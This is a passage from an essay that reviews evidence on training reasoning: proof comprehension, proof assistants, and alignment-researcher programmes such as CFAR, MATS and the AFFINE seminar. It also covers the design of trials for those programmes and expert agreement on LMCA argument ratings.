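The third experiment, with 107 first-year students in their ordinary calculus lectures, is the most useful for anyone planning a course. Half spent 15 minutes on a self-explanation training booklet, and the other half spent the same time on a booklet about time management. The trained students scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a proof they read straight afterwards, and 0.35 higher on a different proof 20 days later. On that later proof, the average trained student scored higher than about 64% of the untrained students.

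The tests in the lecture hall were shorter and less reliable than the laboratory test, but this would have reduced the original effect of 0.95 only to about 0.89. The effect was more likely smaller because students in the lecture hall didn't have to explain every line aloud just before the test. Even so, few studies of reasoning courses combine random assignment, a substitute activity for the comparison group and a delayed test on new material, and this effect is large for 15 minutes of work.

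Students received no feedback on their explanations, so the training probably got them to use an ability they already had rather than building a new one. Hodds and colleagues share this interpretation. A researcher who already uses this ability when reading might gain little, although third-year students in the first experiment seemed to benefit as much as first-years.

Students can learn less from a proof when it is explained to them than when they have to explain it to themselves. Hodds and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some students studied proofs with on-screen highlighting and recorded commentary, while others spent the same time on the text alone. The students given the commentary retained less, possibly because they didn't have to work out the links in the proofs themselves.

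Psychologists first studied self-explanation outside mathematics, with students reading a physics textbook, and it later helped 13- and 14-year-olds learn about the circulation of the blood. Hodds and colleagues expected it to work especially well for proofs because proofs contain so many logical links. A reader who looks for an unstated link in a correct proof will find one, but in a conceptual paper there may be no link to find, and a reader determined to explain every line may invent a justification for a bad step. None of the 14 questions in the first experiment required students to find a mistake, so the training may help people understand sound arguments without making them much better at catching unsound ones.

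### Testing whether someone has understood

The comprehension tests in these experiments follow the model in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012). The first experiment tests comprehension of a proof that there are infinitely many triadic primes. A number is triadic if it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and monadic if it leaves a remainder of 1.

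Suppose the only triadic primes were 3, 7, 11 and 19. Multiplying 7, 11 and 19 together, then multiplying by 4 and adding 3, gives M = 5,855. M is triadic, and none of the four primes divides it. It is also odd, so if it had no triadic prime factors, all its prime factors would be monadic. But the product of monadic numbers is always monadic, and M isn't. M must therefore have a triadic prime factor that isn't on the list, in this case 1,171. The same method works for any finite list of triadic primes, so no such list is complete.

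The model divides comprehension into seven parts. The questions below are lightly reworded from the test.

| What the student must understand | Sample question |
| --- | --- |
| Terms | What does it mean for a number to be triadic? |
| Why a claim is justified | If 3 doesn't divide the product of 4 and the other triadic primes, why doesn't it divide M? |
| Logical structure | Which later claims depend on the fact that products of monadic numbers are monadic? |
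| Overall idea | How does the proof reach the conclusion that M must be monadic? |
| Method | What would M be in a proof about primes that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 6? |
| Examples | If 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only triadic primes, what would M be? |
| Role of each part | Why does the proof include the claim about products of monadic numbers? |

A student who had memorised every line could recite the fact about monadic numbers without knowing what it was for. As Hodds and colleagues point out, recalling three lines of a proof in the wrong order isn't evidence of understanding it, because much of a line's meaning comes from its relation to the others. In a largely factual subject, by contrast, recalling three facts in any order is some evidence of knowledge.

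One of the harder questions was why the same method can't prove that there are infinitely many monadic primes. It fails because two triadic numbers can have a monadic product, as in 3 × 7 = 21, so a monadic M could be a product of triadic primes alone, without contradiction. To see this, a student has to know which fact the original proof depends on most.

Similar questions would work for a philosophical argument. This kind of test is attractive for conceptual research because two people who disagree about an argument's conclusion can still agree on which claims depend on its second premise, or on whether the argument would still hold with a different example.

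The 14-question test had a reliability of 0.73, which is good enough to compare groups but weak for choosing between individuals. A score of 18 out of 28 is uncertain by about four points either way, which is as large as the gap between the trained and untrained groups. A programme would need a longer test, or several tests, to rank applicants with similar scores.

### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

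Even mathematicians don't always agree on whether an argument is a proof. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians about whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. People who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. Those who had accepted it usually didn't change their minds when they saw a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

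A mathematician who had overlooked an error would probably concede once a colleague pointed it out. Some of those who didn't concede may have been stubborn, but the split between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that many had a different standard for what a proof may omit. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

The study covers one argument, so it can't show how often such disagreements occur. Mathematicians would presumably agree much more often about a proof with a blatant error, or one with every step spelled out. Proof-checking software such as Lean removes this kind of disagreement by forcing people to spell out every step. But most proofs, like nearly all conceptual arguments, leave some steps for the reader to fill in. If a question this basic divides mathematicians, people running a training programme can't expect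 markers to agree just because they are experts. They could at least tell the markers beforehand which steps a candidate may skip.

Markers should also not know whose work they are reading. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments that supposedly came from other mathematicians or from students. Their judgments of the same argument depended partly on who they thought had written it.

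Raters disagree more when the ratings are more general. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein had mathematicians rate a single proof for beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness, and found widespread disagreement on all four. The disagreement about precision is a little discouraging for anyone hoping to score precision in philosophy.

Asking people to compare proofs works better. *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues) used comparative judgement, in which people repeatedly choose the better of two items and researchers combine the choices into a ranking. It found extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians about how well different proofs of the same statement explained it. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found the method reliable for ranking written answers about what mathematicians mean by proof.

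These studies involved different qualities and material, so they don't prove that comparison is the better method. A combined ranking also averages out individual judges' quirks, and two mathematicians chosen at random might still disagree fairly often. But a programme with thirty places mainly needs to rank its applicants, so comparison suits it well, provided it has enough judges.

### Software that checks every step

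A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks a proof as the user writes it. It can give the rapid, unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought people need to become skilled. Suppose a student knows that it is raining and that if it is raining, the match is off. The student wants to prove that the match is off. Lean displays the two facts and the goal. If the student offers "it is raining" as the proof, Lean reports an error, because that statement is not the goal. If the student applies the "if … then" fact, the goal changes to "it is raining", which the student already knows.

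Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara taught volunteers to use the Lean theorem prover alongside a first-year course in Zurich (*Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2025). The five Lean students averaged 46 out of 60 in the final exam, compared with 34.9 for about 35 classmates. The two groups had done equally well on the first exercise sheet, which Bottoni and colleagues used to check that the volunteers weren't better students to begin with. But the median score was 19 out of 20 in both groups, so the sheet was too easy to reveal a difference. The volunteers also had eleven extra teaching sessions, which might have helped them even without the software.

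*The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with a better comparison group. Waterproof is a proof assistant that lets people write in something close to ordinary English. The study compared 16 first-year students in Utrecht who had done at least five exercises in it with 46 first-year students there whose classes didn't use it.

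On a pen-and-paper quiz, the Waterproof users spelled out more of their reasoning. They announced an average of 4.3 separate cases, against 2.8 in the other classes, and more often named a specific example to show that something exists (2.3 times against 1.5). Some still wrote this way in the final exam, in Dutch, although the software works in English. Students who did more Waterproof exercises also got somewhat higher quiz grades, but this weak association could be due to chance.

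The students chose whether to use Waterproof, and careful students may be both more explicit and more willing to try it. However, the steps that Waterproof users wrote out more often were the ones it requires, as one would expect if they had learned them from the software. Otte and colleagues regard the results as suggestive and don't claim to have shown a cause.

Immediate feedback doesn't help if students ignore it or if the software does the thinking. The Waterproof users rated the feedback they received lower than the other students rated theirs, perhaps because they saw error messages as obstacles rather than feedback. *Hazel Prover* (2026) reports that after the first trial of another proof assistant, students had difficulty writing proofs on paper and hadn't been doing enough of the reasoning steps themselves. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) warns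 that built-in commands may complete steps that students can't do by hand. *LeanTutor* (2026) notes that students also struggle with the specialised syntax of most such tools.

*Proof Assistants for Teaching* (2025), a survey of the field, found relatively few analyses of whether skill with a proof assistant carries over to proofs on paper, which are much closer to proof-assistant work than arguments about AI are. The best evidence so far is that people who practise being explicit in a proof assistant may remain explicit without it.

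### From proofs to conceptual arguments

Being explicit is valuable in conceptual work. Someone used to proofs will want to know exactly what "agent" means before discussing whether a system is one, and will notice if the word changes meaning partway through an argument. They also have practice at stopping when a step doesn't follow. For example, someone who reads that an AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal should stop and look for the missing premise.

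A mathematical argument with a real gap isn't a proof, however small the gap, but a conceptual argument with a gap may still make its conclusion fairly likely. Proof exercises give people little practice at estimating how much a gap matters, and a researcher who treats every gap as fatal will throw away good arguments.

Proof courses also give students little practice at choosing definitions. Students are given the meanings of "bounded" and "triadic", and nobody marks them on whether these were good concepts to introduce. This matters more now that AI systems can produce machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, because someone still has to judge whether the formal statement captures what people meant. Suppose an AI proves in Lean that a system never takes a harmful action without permission. If the code defines "harmful" so narrowly that nothing the system can do counts as harmful,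 the theorem is true and Lean will accept the proof, but it is no evidence that the system is safe.

Research mathematicians can often judge a choice of definition by the theorems it leads to. For example, they don't count 1 as prime because 6 would then have two prime factorisations, 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one would need an exception. Researchers who want to define manipulation have no such theorem to test a definition against. Training in proof can help them work out that a proposed definition would cover a salesperson's flattery, but they still have to decide whether it should.

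## What has been tried in training alignment researchers?

Several people have tried to train alignment researchers without waiting for evidence from philosophy or proof courses. Their programmes last from a few days to a few months. They have often asked participants whether the training helped, but have rarely tested whether it did. People in the field also disagree about whether the skill can be taught.

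### Can anyone teach it?

The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks the most important ability is noticing a fatal difficulty in a plan before anybody else points it out. He calls this "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and writes that he doesn't know how to train it into others. He tried very hard to find a replacement for himself and failed.

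Yudkowsky also doubts that outsiders can recognise the ability. He thinks brilliant people from fields with quick feedback may do much worse without that feedback. In his view, neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading have better odds than someone picked at random.

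Yudkowsky argues that a core researcher is someone who could have written the list without reading it first. No graduate of a course could pass this test, because the course would count as prompting. But he adds that noticing and fixing the list's mistakes takes the same ability. A trainer could test for that ability by giving people a plan that nobody has criticised yet and seeing what they find.

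Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that training people in this shouldn't be that hard. He connects the ability with security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail instead of checking that it works. He once had no security mindset, and he credits years of Yudkowsky's examples with giving him some. In his view, the main problem is that few people have seriously tried to teach it. Computer security experts need the same habit and have presumably thought about how to teach it.

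One reader of that reply remembered learning security mindset as an intern. The instructors presented a cipher with a convincing explanation of why it was hard to break, then broke it by attacking an assumption behind the explanation, such as who had access to the hardware. The interns then looked for weaknesses themselves. But interns needed a referral to get in, and the reader wondered whether the training had only brought out an aptitude they already had.

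Both people are judging their own improvement, and Mowshowitz's education took years. Their stories are some evidence that examples can help, but we can't tell from them how often.

Other researchers think that people learn research by doing it. When somebody asked between 12 and 20 people at alignment organisations how they improve, more than half either had no answer, argued that such messy work doesn't lend itself to direct improvement, or said that the best way to improve is to do the work and stay alert. But years of practice improve judgment only if something corrects it. In a fellowship, the mentor corrects it, which helps only as far as the mentor's own judgment is good. Yudkowsky doubts the judgment of most of the field.

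### The Center for Applied Rationality

Mowshowitz suggested that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) might take on the job. CFAR's four-day workshops teach general habits, such as spending five timed minutes on any important problem you notice, or anticipating what could block a plan. The workshops don't teach alignment, but CFAR has studied its own results more carefully than most such programmes.

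In 2012 CFAR ran a small randomised trial, admitting 15 applicants and keeping 17 others as a comparison group. A year later, the admitted applicants showed no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise. They showed gains on brief measures of emotional stability and of belief that they could solve their problems, but CFAR had asked about so many things that some differences would appear by luck. A trial of this size will usually detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a benefit as large as that of a good university course.

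A larger follow-up, Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, compared people's answers shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 filled in the second.

| Measure | Change after about a year (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Uses effective approaches to projects | +0.45 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 |
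| Finds new techniques that work | +0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 |
| Happiness | +0.19 |
| Income | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Has useful conversations about own flaws and strategies | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzle | +0.19 (not significant) |

Only the last row tests reasoning. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though most people say it's impossible to tell. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her.

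Before the workshop, 34% got this right, compared with 43% afterwards. Keys gave the question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half a year later, so that nobody could answer from memory. That left about 60 people in each group, and a comparison this small would usually miss a difference of less than about 25 percentage points. Three other tests, including one of calibration, were split the same way and had the same problem. With so few answers to each question, Keys couldn't detect the biases even in the participants as a whole, so there was little hope of detecting a change in those biases. The study therefore can't show whether CFAR improved anyone's reasoning.

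The self-reports did improve, but Keys acknowledges that this might be misleading. CFAR teaches that planning for obstacles is a good idea, so graduates may claim to do it more because they now know it's the right answer. Keys also checked whether satisfied participants were more likely to reply. For two workshops, extra reminders raised the response rate to 88%, and the average gain was the same as in the full sample, which is some evidence that they weren't.

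Participants may sign up at a low point and recover regardless of the workshop, which is harder to rule out without a comparison group. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point, and their answers were split. Keys found that people surveyed after 15 months had improved no more than people surveyed after six months. This is evidence against steady growth unrelated to the workshop, but a recovery completed in the first few months would produce the same result.

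CFAR was still running workshops in 2025. One participant felt they had gained at least two of the last few skills they were missing, but they had flown in from Australia and weren't sure the trip had been worth the time (*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*).

### John Wentworth's exercises

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, designed a course much closer to conceptual research. He taught it in MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers do alignment research under a mentor. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, by a participant, describes the late 2022 version, which ran online for six weeks, with four sessions a week that usually lasted about an hour. These are some of the exercises.

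| Exercise | What participants did | How they could tell whether they had done well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game tree | One person listed proposals for aligning AI, the others attacked them, and the first tried to repair them | Each other's opinions |
| Ball and cup | Took measurements of a ramp and worked out where to put a cup to catch a ball rolling off it, ideally at the first try | The ball landed in the cup or didn't |
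| Misleading experiments | Read summaries of experiments and explained how each might not measure what it was meant to | Each other's opinions |
| Reader's mental picture | Explained a piece of mathematics in writing, and asked a partner what they pictured as they read | Comparison with what the writer had meant |
| Boundaries | Wrote a mathematical definition of an agent's "boundary", then asked what would go wrong if someone relied on it | Any counterexamples they found |
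| Existing evidence | Looked for a real-world analogy to a safety proposal, such as jury trials for a scheme in which AIs debate before a human judge | Each other's opinions |
| Important questions | Wrote down what mattered most in the field and planned around it | Wentworth's comments |

Together, these exercises let people practice most of the skill. The boundaries exercise gives practice in drawing distinctions, the game tree in judging criticisms, and the last one in choosing what to work on, which philosophy seminars and proof courses mostly leave out. However, only the ball and cup exercise has an indisputable answer.

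In one exercise that failed, participants were supposed to state a conjecture about some informal idea and then try to prove it. Wentworth, who had run the exercise before with people selected differently, commented afterwards that many in this group had defined their idea precisely but never claimed that anything followed from the definition, so they had nothing to prove. A rating form might not have caught this, because the participant who wrote the account found the exercise exciting and wanted to try it again, even while admitting to having used a statement that "didn't really make sense".

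Wentworth also thought that many of the exercises had needed more time, and that people can't tell from a description which ones will help them. The participant's account supports the first point, since they and several others made little progress during the week on experiments.

Nobody tested participants before and after. The MATS website quotes Thomas Larsen, who had worked with Wentworth in the summer of 2022, as saying that MATS helped him learn alignment more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. He would otherwise have studied a difficult branch of mathematics alone, mainly because he liked it. Larsen could only guess how fast he would have learned that way, and a fellowship naturally quotes its most satisfied graduates.

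MATS's report on its summer 2023 programme covers all 60 fellows, who worked with 15 mentors, including Wentworth. On a scale where 10 meant a significant improvement, the fellows gave themselves an average of 7.0 for steering their own research and 5.9 for working out how that research would reduce the danger from AI. Most (61%) thought that at least half of the programme's value came from their relationship with their mentor.

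MATS came close to collecting much better evidence. Halfway through the research phase, every fellow submitted a plan describing a danger from AI, a way to reduce it and a project that would help. Seven former fellows and a staff member graded the plans against a written scoring guide. MATS could have seen whether the plans improved if the fellows had also written one on arrival and another at the end, and the graders hadn't known when each was written.

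### Raymond Arnold's puzzles

Raymond Arnold started from the complaint that alignment researchers rarely find out whether they are thinking well. In *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning* (2023), a published conversation, Arnold traces the idea to 2021, when a colleague argued that alignment depends on philosophical competence and that people should prove themselves in a subject, such as physics, where others can judge their competence. Others objected that spending months or years on this would be a waste. Arnold wondered whether a much faster version was possible, and whether it should test philosophical competence or train it.

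The faster version used *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little mathematics. Arnold's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) describes the routine. You work on a puzzle until you are 95% sure of your answer, look up the solution, and work out how you could have solved it better. You judge yourself partly on the answer but mainly on whether you learned something about how to think. You also check now and then whether you are getting better at the puzzles and at your job.

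Several rounds of brainstorming, modelling and estimating on Arnold's first puzzle felt very productive but led to the wrong answer. A study partner who relied more on thought experiments got it right. Without the book's answer to check against, Arnold would have had no reason to suspect the method.

Arnold then tried a planning exercise with the video game *Baba Is You*. Players normally solve each level by moving things around to see what happens, but Arnold forbade this. They had to write a complete plan, give a probability for each step, and aim to succeed on the first attempt. If they met something unfamiliar, they had to guess two or three ways it might work.

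Three junior alignment researchers did this, each alone with Arnold. Two were new to the game and got through the first levels without much trouble before reaching a harder one. The third had played before and started at a harder level. Each stared at their hard level for a while and decided that it was basically impossible unless some particular assumption was true. None would normally have believed the assumption, but they gave it about a 70% chance of being true. When they carried out their plans, the assumptions turned out to be false.

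Each of them then found another doubtful assumption that would make the level solvable, was about 70% confident in it, and failed again. The same thing happened a third time, except that one of them, having just been wrong, went down to 60%. All nine of their predictions were wrong. Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and saw much the same, including people who were 90% sure of plans that failed.

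If 70% had been the right probability each time, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because one person's three attempts at a level aren't independent. But even counting only the three first attempts, the chance that all of them would fail would have been less than 3%.

A published puzzle has a solution, so the players were right that if a level looks impossible, something they believe about it must be wrong. But they concluded that the wrong belief was probably the only candidate they had thought of. This follows only if they had already considered nearly every alternative, a premise they had missed. Alignment researchers who reason like this are in a worse position, because nobody has guaranteed them that a solution exists.

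Arnold later ran the exercise with a mixed group of younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of them rather pessimistic, and thought they did better overall. One made a correct plan on the first try. Another failed, but had given the plan a suitably low probability of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, made three attempts and gave each about a 50% chance of success. Bob had expected to be surprised, but made kinds of mistakes Bob hadn't considered at all, even in a small artificial world with plenty of time to think. Bob came away shaken, unsure whether long-term planning works, and alarmed at how confidently others talk about events several steps ahead.

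This doesn't show that training worked, because the second group were different people and hadn't taken a course that the first group missed. Pessimists will also seem well calibrated on any task where most first plans fail, just as people who had learned to lower their confidence did on hard quizzes. The one correct plan is better evidence of skill than the low estimates are. The exercise is a promising test because it has shown that bright people in the field can make this error three times in a row, but it is not yet known whether doing the exercise helps anyone stop making it.

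Arnold later ran three-day workshops that start with puzzles, move on to participants' biggest open problems and finish with their ordinary work. The results are mostly impressions. At two or three earlier workshops on a related technique, with about 25 people each, roughly a quarter raised their hands when Arnold asked who had noticed a valuable effect. Arnold has since put more effort into helping people track whether the skills improve their own work, reasoning that a randomised trial shows only what helps on average. Individual tracking makes sense for someone deciding whether to keep up a habit, but a funder deciding whether to pay for a hundred places needs to know the average effect.

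### Do puzzles train people to find questions?

One commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* objected that puzzles can't train the hardest part of early science, which is finding the question, because a puzzle already supplies one. When Darwin joined the *Beagle*, he assumed, like nearly every other naturalist, that species were permanent. Feedback could have sharpened his predictions about rock formations, but it is hard to see what feedback would have led him to wonder whether species change. The commenter also feared that a taste for quick feedback does harm, because early science often means staying confused for years, and people who want clear results will settle for the nearest question they can answer.

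Arnold replied that this is already happening. Researchers drift towards experiments on current AI systems because the results are easy to see, and those who don't may spend years on a hunch and hope it turns out well. Arnold wants people to learn to invent ways to get feedback on vague problems without losing what was important about them. Arnold also predicted that if the critics spent a day thinking about what feedback would suit early science, they would come up with something worth trying.

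Another critic suspected that practice on small solved problems mostly helps with other small solved problems, but offered Michael Faraday as a counterexample. Faraday got quick feedback from his experiments on electricity and magnetism and was also superb at finding the next question. But unlike Arnold's players, who were given their levels, he chose his own experiments.

I think it is fair to say that the objection succeeds against the exercises and not against the project.

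Darwin's case doesn't rule out an exercise in finding questions. A teacher could, for instance, give students the evidence that scientists in an obscure field had at a certain date, and compare the questions the students ask with the ones that turned out to matter.

### The AFFINE seminar

The organisers of AFFINE, a seminar that first ran in 2026, wanted to train precise conceptual reasoning. They argue that AI systems are improving fastest at well-specified problems with checkable answers, so alignment will increasingly depend on people who can find the right questions and state them clearly. They also think most training programmes discourage newcomers from doing this, because newcomers who must produce a result in a few months have to accept somebody else's framing of the problem.

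Thirty people, most with a substantial background in science or mathematics, lived and worked together for a month. Mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice, but participants did most of the teaching. They could use an app to list topics they were willing to explain, and others booked sessions with them. The organisers hoped that explaining an idea would force people to rethink it. They also told participants that nobody would judge them on output.

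At first the participants didn't believe this, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that they were there for ambitious theoretical work, not for anything they could make much progress on in a month. The organisers would judge the seminar by how freely participants came to think. They admit "We can't measure that", but believe they achieved it in the end, and cite the number of whiteboards people filled.

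On average, participants gave 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, 8.6 for its effect on their picture of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later, they were still in touch with about seven people from the seminar. The organisers write that the numbers don't matter and warn against staring at them for too long.

The most interesting figure, the 8.6, suggests that people's views changed a lot, but a month of conversation with persuasive people could do that whether or not the new views were more accurate. Peer teaching could also have spread mistakes among the thirty people. For the next seminar, the organisers plan to introduce the hard problems earlier and include practice in proposing and attacking ideas in turn, much as in Wentworth's game tree. Those exercises would at least leave written objections that outsiders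 could assess.

### Why ratings and jobs don't show learning

When asked how likely they were to recommend their programme, MATS fellows in 2023 gave it 8.9 out of 10, and AFFINE scored 9.1. MATS expects a research project by the end of the summer, while AFFINE discourages people from aiming at results. The scores don't show whether one approach is much better at teaching people to reason, because people also recommend a programme for the company, the housing or the sense of purpose.

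A few enthusiasts can also raise the average of self-ratings. When MATS asked fellows how much its coaching service had been worth to them, the average answer was $3,705, but the median was $750.

Jobs and grants are more objective than ratings, but they have several possible causes. MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants for that summer, and people who pass such a selection might well have found research jobs anyway. Fellows also met about five potential collaborators each, and a job found through a new contact is a benefit but not evidence of better reasoning. For 94% of fellows, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the fellow continuing the research at 7 or more out of 10, but this praise is hard to interpret because mentors had mostly chosen the fellows themselves.

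### A trial that programmes could afford

Keys decided against a control group in 2015 because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. A programme that runs twice a year can mostly avoid this problem. It could accept 120 people who are free in both seasons and randomly assign them to spring or autumn. Both groups would take the same tests after the spring group finishes and before the autumn group starts.

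With 60 people in each group, the trial would usually detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, or about 0.4 if everyone also took an entry test that correlated at 0.6 with the final one. That is sensitive enough to detect an effect the size of the Princeton argument-mapping seminar's (0.71), but it could miss one like the 0.35 that remained 20 days after self-explanation training. A single seminar of thirty people is far too small, so several programmes would have to use the same design.

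The tests should use material that nobody has practised on. Participants could look for the flaw in short arguments, some of which are sound, so that people who reject everything lose marks. They could plan puzzle levels using Arnold's method, with easy levels mixed in so that pessimism alone doesn't earn a good score. They could also criticise a new alignment proposal and list the questions they would pursue, with their answers assessed by judges who don't know which group each participant is in. The organisers should name one main outcome in advance, which CFAR did not do in 2012, and test people again six months later, ideally by hiding a flawed assumption in an ordinary piece of work.

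Comparing fellows with people on a waiting list doesn't show what caused an improvement, since a month of free time and good company might be enough. To test the view that people learn research by doing it, a programme could randomly assign half of its fellows to exercises like Wentworth's and let the other half spend the same hours on their own projects. Both groups would get equal time with mentors.

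Arnold has sketched another design that needs no waiting list. Over a few months, a large group works through difficult problems from several very different fields, each person in a random order. Along the way, they predict whether their current approach will work. If the programme teaches something general, people who meet a given problem late should do better on it than people who met it early. Arnold would add a group that doesn't take the programme. This group would be useful because people who meet a problem late may also be more tired or more used to being tested.

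All of these designs compare averages, which is a limitation if Yudkowsky is right about how rare the crucial ability is. If only one person in a hundred could acquire it, a group of 60 trained people would probably include none, and at most one or two, so the averages would hardly move. A trial could show that a course makes ordinary researchers better at finding flaws. Showing whether a course can produce another Yudkowsky would take many more participants, and judges able to recognise the exceptional ones.

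## Can experts agree on which arguments are good?

Judges can't show that a course improved people's critiques of alignment proposals unless they broadly agree on which critiques are good. Cooper and colleagues have tested for such agreement more directly than anyone else. Their dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains texts that take a position, objections to those texts, and expert ratings of the objections. They built it to test AI models, but they also checked whether the experts agreed with each other, because comparing a model with experts makes sense only if they do.

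The dataset is based on the idea that people can agree on the quality of an argument without agreeing on its conclusion. By August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 texts, on subjects ranging from ethics and decision theory to the risks of advanced AI.

### Seven ratings for each objection

Raters score every objection from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The table shows three raters' scores for the two objections to the proof about Aunt Dahlia.

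| Dimension | What raters judge | Objection to the first premise | Objection to the second premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrality | How much the argument depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
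| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both objections are clear, brief and aimed at the claim the proof depends on most. If raters added up points for relevance, clarity and focus, the failed objection would score quite well. Cooper and colleagues instead have raters start with strength multiplied by centrality, which is close to zero for the failed objection. Raters then adjust the overall score for qualities such as insight and clear writing.

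Multiplying strength by centrality also helps because raters often can't tell whether an objection is a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. Four raters scored the objection that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still requires voters to think strategically. Their strength scores ran from 0.55 to 0.94 and their centrality scores from 0.33 to 0.50, but their overall scores ran only from 0.27 to 0.35. A test that gave applicants a separate mark for judging centrality would probably be less reliable than one that gave only an overall mark.

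The scoring guide also has rules for cases where raters would otherwise disagree. If a text is ambiguous, raters rely mainly on the plausible reading that is worst for the objection. They give no credit for pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, or for a general complaint that the text fails to justify its claims. Rating an objection to a short text takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

### Six raters and 52 objections

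To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 objections to 19 texts without seeing each other's ratings. Two more people rated 43 and 23 of the objections. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences, and revised their ratings. They were told to change a rating only for a reason to do with the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues calculated the average gap between each rater's ratings and the group's final average. Half of this gap normally comes from the overall score and half from the other dimensions. The ranges in the table run from the smallest gap for any rater to the largest.

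| Average gap from the final average | The 23 objections that all six rated | All 52 objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters, before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters, after discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best AI model they tested | 0.153 | 0.169 |

Before any discussion, raters were typically about a tenth of the scale away from the group's final average. The post-discussion figures overstate agreement, because each person's own ratings are part of the average and because, after eight hours of talking, the raters had all heard the same reasons.

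Much of the improvement may not have needed a discussion. Emery Cooper, who has rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings, and her gap fell from 0.123 to 0.077. After the meetings, everyone's gap was between 0.058 and 0.069, so rechecking accounted for at least 70% of her total improvement. She had made many of those ratings under earlier versions of the scoring guide, so she may have had more to correct than the others. She could also see ratings by AI models while rechecking, but thought they helped little. Asking raters to recheck their own ratings a week later would be easy to try before organising meetings.

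The discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters came to agree closely on how strong an objection was even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is what Cooper and colleagues had hoped for. Three disagreements remained large:

- In one, raters read the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
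- Another concerned a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The objection compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison.
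- The last concerned a proposal that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The objection is that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone who proposes relocating households has presumably thought of this, and under the scoring guide such obvious points earn little. But raters disagreed about how far that applied here, and their scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

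Disputes over intuitions, like the one about legs, were much rarer than disputes over interpretation. Raters often differed over what a text was meant to establish, or how much detail an objection needs to count as a refutation. If an objection vaguely points towards a good argument, only generous readers will fill in the rest. People running a test can reduce these disputes by choosing texts that state their conclusion and background assumptions. They can also choose objections that need several explicit steps, because readers don't accidentally read a complicated argument into a vague sentence.

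Raters also found it easier to agree at the ends of the scale. They could usually explain why one of them had given 0.01 and another 0.1. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes differed by nearly 0.3 and could not find a concrete reason.

### A ceiling of about 0.85

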